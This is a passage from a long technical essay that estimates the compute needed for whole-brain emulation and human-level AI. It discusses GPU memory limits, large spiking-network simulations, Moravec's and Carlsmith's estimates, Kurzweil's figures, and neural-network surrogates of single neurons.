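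This mistake doesn't affect the final number of chips, because memory is the tighter limit. The machine has to store every synapse, including the inactive ones. At 32 bytes each, including the variables needed for learning, 170 trillion synapses take up 5.4 petabytes (5.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes). Storing each value in fewer bits might reduce that to 3.5 petabytes. At that size, the simulation would need about 44,000 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

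The analysis gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which would rent for $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The simulation keeps all its synapses only at the top of that range. Running it on 20,000 chips requires deleting more than 40% of the synapses, starting with the weakest, and running it on 10,000 requires deleting about 70%. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work after such deletions, and a model without most of its synapses would fail Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for an emulation. If the learning variables also need 32-bit precision, the requirement rises to about 56,000 chips.

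Memory speed could also still be a problem. If each neuron fires once per second on average, the simulation would read and write about 11 petabytes of synapse data each second. Roughly 3,600 H100s could move that much at full memory speed. But the data for a neuron's synapses are scattered in memory, and the analysis assumes that chips reach only 10–30% of their full speed on such data. The simulation would then need 12,000 to 36,000 chips, and three times as many at three spikes per second. The claim that memory speed stops being the limit therefore depends on a low firing rate.

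### Simulations that have actually run

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. One simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. Summaries usually give the speed of the slowest case, 1/120 of real time. The firing rate in that case is about ten times what the brain's energy supply allows, by Sandberg's estimate.

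Raising the firing rate more than fourfold less than doubled the running time. A straight line through the three results gives a running time of nearly 50 seconds for a network that never fires, so the machine probably spends much of its time on work it does at every step, regardless of how often neurons fire.

The network had 47.8 trillion synapses, well below the usual estimates for a human brain, and even that number may be too high. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. That gives 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the reported total. Perhaps they counted two types of receptor at each connection.

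In a larger run, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. Slow communication between nodes is one reason the speed was so low, because the messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes and the network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Much of CerebroSim's engineering goes into bundling these messages.

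CerebroSim can save memory by recomputing synapses instead of storing them. Izhikevich's program, which took 50 days to simulate one second on 27 processors, did the same. Sandberg and Bostrom considered his model poorly suited to emulation because it didn't store its synapses. A program can regenerate random connections from a formula, but it has to store connection strengths that come from a real brain or change through learning.

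Models with more detailed neurons have run only at much smaller scales. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a US research organisation, announced that it and Japanese partners had simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. The simulation had almost ten million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, around 2% of their maximum. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses. If the compute needed rises in proportion to the number of synapses, simulating a human brain in the same way and at the same speed would take thousands of Fugakus.

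An older simulation shows how far the computing capacity needed in practice can exceed an estimate based on counting operations. In 2006 researchers simulated 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. They used 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of nominal capacity, which Sandberg and Bostrom report as 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse. However, each simulated second took 5,942 seconds to run, so a real-time simulation would have needed about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse. That is nearly 80 times the 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse in the 2025 scenario, for neurons of similar complexity.

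### What the models leave out

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no learning, no signal delays between neurons, and few of the brain's receptor and ion channel types. Both 2025 scenarios also omit long-term learning. Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain emulation whose synapses could not change would probably resemble "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", meaning it could not form new lasting memories.

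Adding some form of learning need not take much more computation. A 2007 simulation of 8 million simple neurons included a rule that adjusted synapses according to the timing of spikes, and ran only ten times slower than real time. Finding the right rule is harder. Long-term changes in real synapses depend on gene activity, and nobody knows whether a model can leave gene activity out.

Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond to other signals. Researchers know of hundreds of them, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they have validated sensors for only about 12 to 15.

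The wiring in human-scale models is mostly guesswork. Lu and colleagues used scans of a co-author's brain, divided into about 24,000 blocks averaging 3.6 million neurons each. The scans gave estimates of how strongly blocks were connected, but not the direction of the connections or which neurons they joined. Synapse-level maps exist for only tiny pieces of human brain. The largest covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

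Lu and colleagues compared their model with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. At rest, the model's signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, but the researchers had tuned the model to match those same signals. They tuned it on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 connections each, and found that much larger networks with the same settings produced very similar signals. If a network hundreds of times smaller can match the scans about as well, the match is little evidence that the larger one has the right wiring or enough detail.

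### How much detail is enough

An emulation can ignore small-scale processes if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level at which the larger behaviour no longer depends on the finer details. Computers have this separation, so someone can predict what a program will do from its logic without calculating the currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies affect the large-scale flow. If the brain had no such level above that of atoms, emulating it would be infeasible.

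In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants put the necessary detail somewhere from the spiking network to the metabolome. That range corresponds to 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, after correcting the spiking-network figure. Two participants thought that coarser models might do, and two thought that the first emulations might need to track the states or locations of protein complexes. The necessary detail also depends on the goal, since a model that behaves like a typical human might need less than one that preserves a particular person's memories.

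Evidence from small animals is mixed. A model of more than 127,000 fruit-fly neurons, built from a real wiring diagram, agreed with what was already known about the circuits for feeding and grooming. This suggests that simple neuron models can be enough for some behaviours when the wiring is right. But although scientists mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, Schons describes the behaviour of today's digital worms as limited and often inaccurate.

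The worm's neurons might need more detailed models, but a model with the right level of detail could also fail because its settings are wrong. A wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds, and many different combinations of these settings can produce the same recorded activity.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating the same brain at several levels of detail and checking where the results begin to differ. This requires a detailed model that researchers already trust, and they do not yet have one even for the worm. The first successful emulation might therefore include much more biology than necessary, because nobody would know what was safe to remove. Later versions could need far less compute.

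## What human-level intelligence would cost by any method

Human-level AI has to produce the same results as a human brain but, unlike a brain emulation, doesn't have to reproduce what happens inside one. Its designers can leave out any biology they don't need, or ignore biology altogether. The compute required depends first on what counts as the same results.

### Which tasks, how well and how fast

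Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s large enough that, for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, some program could perform it with that much computing power. Besides the coding and peer-review tasks, his examples include getting a perfect score within six hours on new problems in the style of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. The standard varies by task, since the review only has to match an average peer reviewer's, while very few people have ever achieved a perfect Putnam score.

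There only has to be enough compute to match each human talent separately. If matching Einstein's physics takes *x* FLOP/s and matching a great novelist's writing takes *y*, the amount needed for these two is the larger of *x* and *y*, not their sum.

Taken literally, this definition allows a separate program for every task. A computer could store thousands of programs and run one at a time, which would take more memory but no more FLOP/s. But Carlsmith also counts learning a new task as something the brain can do, and a fixed library of programs can't do that. Human-level AI here means a single system that can do all the tasks, including learning new ones.

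The longer the time limit for a task, the slower the computer can be. A job that takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the limit is one hour, but only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if it is ten hours. The peer review has a limit of a week, though a human reviewer might spend only six hours on it. A machine that worked on the review all week could run at 1/28 the speed of one that had to finish in six hours.

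The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so a system can qualify whether or not it is conscious. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, but not an absurd amount. With unlimited memory, a machine could look up every answer in a giant table and would need almost no arithmetic.

### The minimum, the achieved amount and an amount that is enough

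The achieved amount depends on existing software, so it is undefined until someone has built a system that meets the standard. Estimates based on the brain usually give a different amount from both this and the minimum. It would be enough to run the right program, but possibly nobody knows how to write that program.

In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, the old bridge used 100,000 bricks, so the minimum needed is at most 100,000. A clumsy builder might still use 300,000 on a new bridge, and a clever one might manage with 20,000.

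The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. If he is right, a good estimate of the brain's own computation would also be close to the minimum compute needed by any method. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim.

The question people often ask, how many FLOP/s are equivalent to the brain, makes little sense until somebody explains what they want to know. The same is true of asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, although a builder could work out how many bricks would carry the same load.

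### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings into four groups. He tests them partly by applying each one to an ordinary computer chip, the V100. A good measure of the chip's capacity should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, since that is what the chip can do.

In the simplest sense, the compute needed for human-level AI is the least that would match the brain's performance on its tasks. This minimum depends on how efficient software could possibly be, which nobody knows. It is also a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Even if superintelligent aliens could run human-level AI on today's computers, humans might not work out how to do it soon.

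Another option is to require the system to work like a brain, but it's hard to decide how closely. If a program divides its work between two halves as the brain's hemispheres do, but uses completely different and more efficient methods within each half, it isn't clear whether that is similar enough. Requiring "the same algorithm" doesn't settle it, because even a simple machine can be described at several levels. A programmer who wants to play *Donkey Kong* the way a 6502 microprocessor does could copy the transistors, the logic gates, or only the overall layout, and each choice needs a different amount of compute. Forecasters also have no particular reason to care whether AI resembles a brain.

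A third group of meanings covers only systems that a particular process could find, such as human research or something like evolution. In this group, Carlsmith prefers the compute actually used by the first human-built systems that can do the tasks, because it matters most for forecasts. But estimating it in advance requires predicting what future research and training will produce, which is most of what a forecaster wants to find out.

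The remaining meanings treat the brain as a kind of computer with a speed. Counting its operations per second is difficult because we would first have to choose what counts as an operation. A more promising measure is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task a perfect programmer could make the machine do. For a V100 this is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because no programmer can get more out of it. For a brain, the number depends on what counts as programming. Teaching alone would be limited by the brain's own ways of learning, while a programmer who could rewire synapses at will might be building a different machine.

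Carlsmith found none of these fully satisfactory, so he settled for asking what would be enough.

### Scaling up from the retina

One way to estimate a sufficient amount is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measure the compute the machine uses, and multiply by how much bigger the whole brain is. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres reports on one patch of the image, signalling differences in brightness across space or time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, and the retina handles roughly ten images a second:

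10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec judged the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated the compute needed to match behaviour, rating animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic what they do. He allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that would reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time.

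The multiplier is the weakest step. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give a factor of 1,000 and a total of 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³ based on neuron count. Scaling by volume implies that the average neuron in the brain does 100 times as much computation as one in the retina. Moravec argued that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the two kinds of tissue are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

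Even the retina's volume is uncertain. Carlsmith cites measurements that put it at about 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large. He compared the brain with the retina by mass, volume, neuron count, synapse count and energy use, and got multipliers from 10³ to 10⁶. These raise Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain.

The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to different light levels. More recent neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells need much more compute than Moravec estimated. One uses about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for 2,500 cells, or roughly 10⁷ per cell. At that rate, a million cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the whole brain would need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. Scaling up from a second network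 gives 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

These higher figures are unreliable. Predicting a single cell takes the first network almost as much compute as predicting 2,500, so the figure per cell depends mainly on how many cells share one network. With about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, the figure would be 200 times higher. Predicting every spike is also closer to simulating the retina than to performing its function. As Carlsmith points out, an image classifier can name the main object in ten larger, colour pictures a second using about half as much compute as the first network.

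### Comparisons with neural networks

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler applied the same method to neural networks that did recognisably human tasks, comparing the compute each network used with the share of the brain he thought the task occupied. Carlsmith did something similar for image recognition, starting with EfficientNet-B2, which uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture to sort pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then multiplied this by 10, 100 or 1,000, because people see finer detail, know more categories and cope better with unfamiliar images.

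| Task | FLOP/s for human-level performance | Assumed share of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech (Drexler) | 10⁹ | More than 0.1% | Less than 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second (Drexler) | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |
| Classifying images, low estimate (Carlsmith) | 10¹¹ | 0.1–1% | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Classifying images, middle estimate (Carlsmith) | 10¹² | 0.01–0.1% | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
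| Classifying images, high estimate (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ | 0.003–0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. Carlsmith was much less confident in his own version of the estimate, and admits that he more or less made up the factor of 1,000. The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A network that locates several objects in a picture used about 300 times as much compute as the classifier.

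The assumed share of the brain is an even bigger problem. Carlsmith illustrates it by asking, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, neurons there that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. Nobody can say what percentage of such a region an image classifier replaces, and the question may not have an answer.

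How much of the brain a task uses can also be a bad guide to the compute it needs. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally takes a lot of neural activity, but a computer can do it in one operation. Evolution had a very long time to make vision efficient, so image recognition is a fairer test of the brain than translation. If brains are inefficient at translating, Drexler's 10¹³ figure could be far too low for the tasks they do well.

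### Modelling only what affects the task

Carlsmith puts most weight on a method that starts from neurons. The arithmetic resembles an estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain, but he includes a biological detail only if leaving it out would make the system worse at its tasks. He argues that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore everything else in the cell.

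The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. At the low end, he allows one FLOP per arrival, enough to add the connection's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end, he allows 100. About 40 of those would cover how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and the rest are a margin for other complications. Processing the arrivals therefore takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

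The program also has to compute when each of roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires. A simple threshold unit, like those in artificial neural networks, takes one FLOP per update, so 100 updates a second would require 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's simplified spiking model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, without separate compartments, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more than the tasks required.

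Learning could add a lot of compute or very little. Training an artificial network by gradient descent, which adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces errors, roughly doubles the compute per step. A more elaborate model of synapses might multiply it by 2 to 30. But many of the brain's learning mechanisms work over seconds or longer, so a program could update them less often. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning. He expected other signals, such as diffusing chemicals, to add little, because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

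His range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His estimates for synapses, neurons and learning agree closely, but he didn't make them independently, so their agreement is only weak support for the range. He began with one FLOP per arriving spike and checked that a margin of up to 100 times would cover the complications he knew about. The top of the range is also close to the 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s needed for an event-driven brain simulation, because at that end he assumes almost the same kind of model.

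The main objection is that nobody has built a brain model at this level of detail that can do what people do. If synapses needed updating every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives, the updates would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP each. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to copy a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. It used about 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond of activity, or about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith gave this result little weight on its own, because the network had to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might be good enough.

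The range could also be too high. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons, so a program might model groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones, but he noted that showing an amount of compute is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary. The experts he interviewed disagreed, and many said that opinions on this subject rest partly on gut feeling or on the tradition a researcher trained in.

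### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to match the brain's performance. He put the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. Even if 10¹⁵ is enough, it may not be necessary. The minimum could be far lower, and he didn't try to estimate how much lower.

He gave more detailed probabilities for the narrower question of how much compute a model would need if it had a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain.

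| FLOP/s needed for this kind of model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵–10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷–10²¹ | 20% |
| More than 10²¹ | 5% |

These figures give a 45% chance that 10¹⁵ is enough for such a model. Building such a model is one possible method, so the chance that 10¹⁵ is enough for some method is at least 45%. It rises above 50% if there is even a modest chance that a less brain-like system could reach human-level intelligence with less compute.

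The upper figure comes partly from physics. If every operation on 8-bit numbers has to erase at least eight bits, a computer running on the brain's 20 W could perform at most about 10²¹ such operations a second. This doesn't strictly limit what a computer might need to match the brain, because some calculations take a lot of arithmetic but don't, in principle, have to erase any information. For example, finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core. Yet the number and its factors can each be computed from the other, so no information has to be lost.

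Carlsmith was more persuaded by an argument based on how much energy the brain's components use. The brain consumes at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP a second. If each useful step takes at least one molecule, and one FLOP can replace each step, about 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough. Both assumptions are plausible, but the laws of physics don't guarantee either of them.

Carlsmith also considered a comparison, suggested by Christiano, between the brain and a V100 chip. Christiano roughly estimated that the chip moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain, so perhaps its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s also matches or exceeds the brain's processing. But storing one byte for every synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Matching the brain's memory instead of its communication therefore raises the estimate by a factor of thousands, and Carlsmith put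 little weight on the comparison.

### Kurzweil's two figures

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a machine that reproduces the brain's functions, and 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to preserve a particular person's personality.

The lower figure comes from scaling up estimates for parts of the brain, as Moravec had done. Sound-locating software by the researcher Lloyd Watts needed 10¹¹ calculations a second for about 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which implies 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

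Carlsmith reports that Kurzweil reached the higher figure by counting signals. He assumed 10¹⁴ connections that could each reset in five milliseconds, or 200 times a second, which gives about 10¹⁶ signals a second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for interactions within dendrites. But 200 signals a second is about 65 times the average firing rate that Sandberg's energy figure allows. At one spike per second, the same method gives 10¹⁷ calculations a second, only ten times his figure for matching the brain's functions.

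Kurzweil did not always distinguish the brain's throughput from the compute needed for functional equivalence. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he puts the human brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second. He had reached the same number in 1999 by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each. This is an estimate of throughput, and it is close to his 2005 figure for functional equivalence only because he had rounded that figure up.

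## Why intelligence may cost less than simulation

Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation is 1,000 times his figure for matching what the brain does. Nobody has shown that the gap is really that wide, but a short argument shows that the minimum compute needed for human-level AI cannot be the larger of the two:

1. A good enough simulation of a human brain, running in real time, could do whatever that brain can do.
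2. Running the simulation is therefore one way to get human-level AI.
3. The minimum is the lowest amount of compute that any method needs.
4. So the minimum is no higher than the compute needed for the simulation.

Only the first premise is open to much dispute. A few philosophers and scientists deny that any computer could do everything a brain does. The other steps follow from the definitions.

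This limit is harder to estimate because it equals the least compute that a working brain simulation would need, and nobody has a working simulation. The 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s scenario sets a limit only if its model is detailed enough to do human tasks. As it stands, it probably isn't, because it has no long-term learning. If a working simulation had to track every molecule, the limit would be 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which is too high to be useful.

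The argument also sets no limit on the achieved amount. Suppose a good enough simulation needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the first human-level AI needs 10²¹ because its software is wasteful. The minimum is still at most 10¹⁹, so the first system uses at least 100 times the minimum. If simulation software already existed, developers could switch to it and the achieved amount would immediately drop to 10¹⁹. But Schons guesses that the first emulation of a human brain will come in the late 2040s, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Human-level AI may well arrive first.

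### Why the gap could be large

So far, the minimum compute for a task could still equal the compute needed for simulation. But simulation could need much more, because it has to include things that the task may not need.

Much of a neuron's activity, such as pumping ions, making proteins and clearing waste, keeps the cell alive. A modeller who doesn't know which of these processes affect behaviour has to include them all to be safe. Even a process that does affect behaviour may need little compute. For example, neurons release signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which can change how whole circuits respond. But Carlsmith cites evidence that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them, so a program would have to handle these releases far less often than spikes.

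Whole regions of the brain may also be unnecessary for some tasks. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet doctors have reported a few people born without one whose intelligence was only mildly affected, if at all. Carlsmith doubts that leaving it out would save 80% of the compute, because it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use. Some skills, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably also depend on it.

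Imitating one physical system on another adds overhead. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 hours of work by one processor core, so running it in real time would take over 800,000 cores. The molecules belong to a pathway that helps change the strength of the synapse. An artificial neural network changes the strength of a connection with a multiplication and an addition. This rule leaves out most of what the molecules do, but it is enough for a great deal of learning.

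A digital system can avoid the overhead only if the task doesn't depend on the physics. Currents that meet in a wire add up without extra machinery, while a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. If human abilities depend on very large numbers of such operations, every digital method will need enough compute to perform them, whether or not it imitates a brain.

Human-level AI may also need less compute than a brain simulation because it doesn't have to compensate for noisy neurons. Single neurons are unreliable, and the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that this is probably why the brain uses huge numbers of them to represent the same variable. If one neuron's signal is typically off by 50%, and the errors are independent, averaging 2,500 neurons reduces the error to 1%. A computer can store a number that precisely in seven or eight bits, but a simulation of the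 brain would still have to run all 2,500 neurons.

A complicated cell sometimes seems to do something simple. Locusts jump away from approaching objects, and one of the neurons involved appears to use the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body to compute logarithms, sums and products. A program could do that arithmetic directly. But neuroscientists could only work this out because they knew what the circuit was for, which they don't know for most of the brain.

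### Copying a single neuron

The most direct evidence about the size of the gap comes from attempts to replace a detailed model of one neuron with a model that takes less compute. The usual target is a 2011 model by Etay Hay and colleagues, which divides a large pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, into many compartments. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that running this model takes 10¹³ FLOP/s.

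Beniaguev and colleagues, who published their study in 2021, trained their network on this model's responses to random spikes at 1,278 inputs. The network has seven layers with 128 channels each, and Carlsmith estimates its compute per millisecond as follows:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-adds

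Each multiply-add is two FLOP, so the network needs nearly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is a lot for one cell, but in the researchers' own tests an early version ran about 2,000 times faster than the model it copied.

The network scored 0.9911 at predicting spikes on a measure called AUC. This is the chance that it gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond that contains a spike than to a random one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Because spikes are rare, even a score of 0.99 can still come with many false spikes. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so a network that wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of the silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for every real one.

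Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. These receptors open fully only when the surrounding membrane is already active, so nearby inputs can amplify each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors' effects from the cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could copy the cell's behavior.

The network's size is a poor measure of the neuron's complexity. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that Beniaguev's network has 9.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but that its performance was close to its peak with four layers. The paper also describes a four-layer network of this kind that has 31 million parameters, mainly because it uses finer time steps.

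Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the original network was large because its design suited the job badly. It keeps no memory, so every millisecond it has to process a long stretch of past input again. A real neuron carries traces of the past in its voltage and its chemistry. Their "ELM neuron" works in a similar way. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the contents of some memory units, and proposes a change to each unit. The unit then updates itself:

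new value = κ × old value + λ(1 − κ) × proposed change

Here κ = e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time step and τ sets how long the unit retains its value. The model learns τ in training. The constant λ sets how large the changes can be. With a τ of 25 milliseconds, a unit keeps 96% of its old value after one millisecond and half after about 17 milliseconds. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike. Around 20 memory units were enough to reproduce the cell's behavior closely.

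A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs, imitating how synapses share a branch of the dendrite. All the networks below reached an AUC of 0.991, which Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed as good enough.

| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s for one cell | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM (a standard network with memory) | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
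| ELM | 53,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The last three rows are rough estimates that assume one multiply-add per parameter each millisecond, plus a few operations to update the traces. By these estimates, a better design cut the compute needed for the copy by a factor of about 1,000 without changing the cell or the required AUC. An even smaller Branch-ELM, with 5,329 parameters, also passed the threshold.

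The whole-brain figures are probably too high because they treat every neuron as if it were one of the largest in the cortex. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses each. Using the Branch-ELM only for the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex would take 2–4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But many human neurons have far more than 1,278 inputs, which would raise the estimate.

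Spieler and colleagues copied Hay's simulated cell, so their model also lacks anything that Hay's missed. The Branch-ELM performs worse without information about which inputs are neighbours, and none of these networks copies how a neuron learns. Researchers have nevertheless started building circuits from such copies. Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan used neural networks in place of detailed cell models. Davison and Appukuttan think this approach could make large brain simulations more efficient (*A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, 2022).

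A model of a neuron can be even simpler if it has to reproduce less of the cell's behavior. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which a two-layer network was enough to predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate, but not its individual spikes. According to Carlsmith, the network explained 94% of the variation in that rate, and a single layer explained 82%. We don't yet know whether an AI system needs individual spikes or only rates, and the answer could change the compute needed by several orders of magnitude.

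### The case for complicated neurons

Researchers who expect higher compute requirements often point to dendrites. In one study of living animals, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did. These spikes take energy, which suggests they are useful. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a modelled human neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. It also describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold cannot perform this operation, called XOR.

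This is good evidence that a neuron does more than a simple threshold unit. It is weaker evidence that copying a neuron takes a lot of compute, since three threshold units in two layers can compute XOR. Going from 14 dendritic spikes to 25 less than doubles the number of parts to model.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites might add little to the compute needed. Because they branch like a tree, the places where signals can combine in complicated ways can't outnumber the inputs. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs and a threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP. Adding up the inputs and applying the function once takes 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, takes 1,120. With as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

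This comparison assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each input receives one spike a second, an efficient program needs to process only about one spike per millisecond. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would then take far more compute than processing the spikes, and could raise the total a hundredfold. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to work out when neurons fire.

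A single ELM neuron can also do surprisingly hard tasks. In one test, a model has to decide whether a path connects two dots in an image, which it receives as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. The ELM neuron got 77% right, while standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, failed to learn the task. But this version had 150 memory units, many more than it needed to copy the cortical cell, and Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from it about real neurons. A neuron also doesn't have all the abilities of a network that can predict it. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

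Slow chemical changes are harder to dismiss, because they are part of how brains learn. Sleep loss, drugs and even small genetic differences affect memory, and they work through chemistry that most brain models leave out. But slow processes need fewer updates. In adult mice, 3–5% of dendritic spines disappear and new ones form over two weeks. If 5% of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses changed every two weeks, that would be about 7 million changes a second. Even at a million FLOP each, they would need only 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

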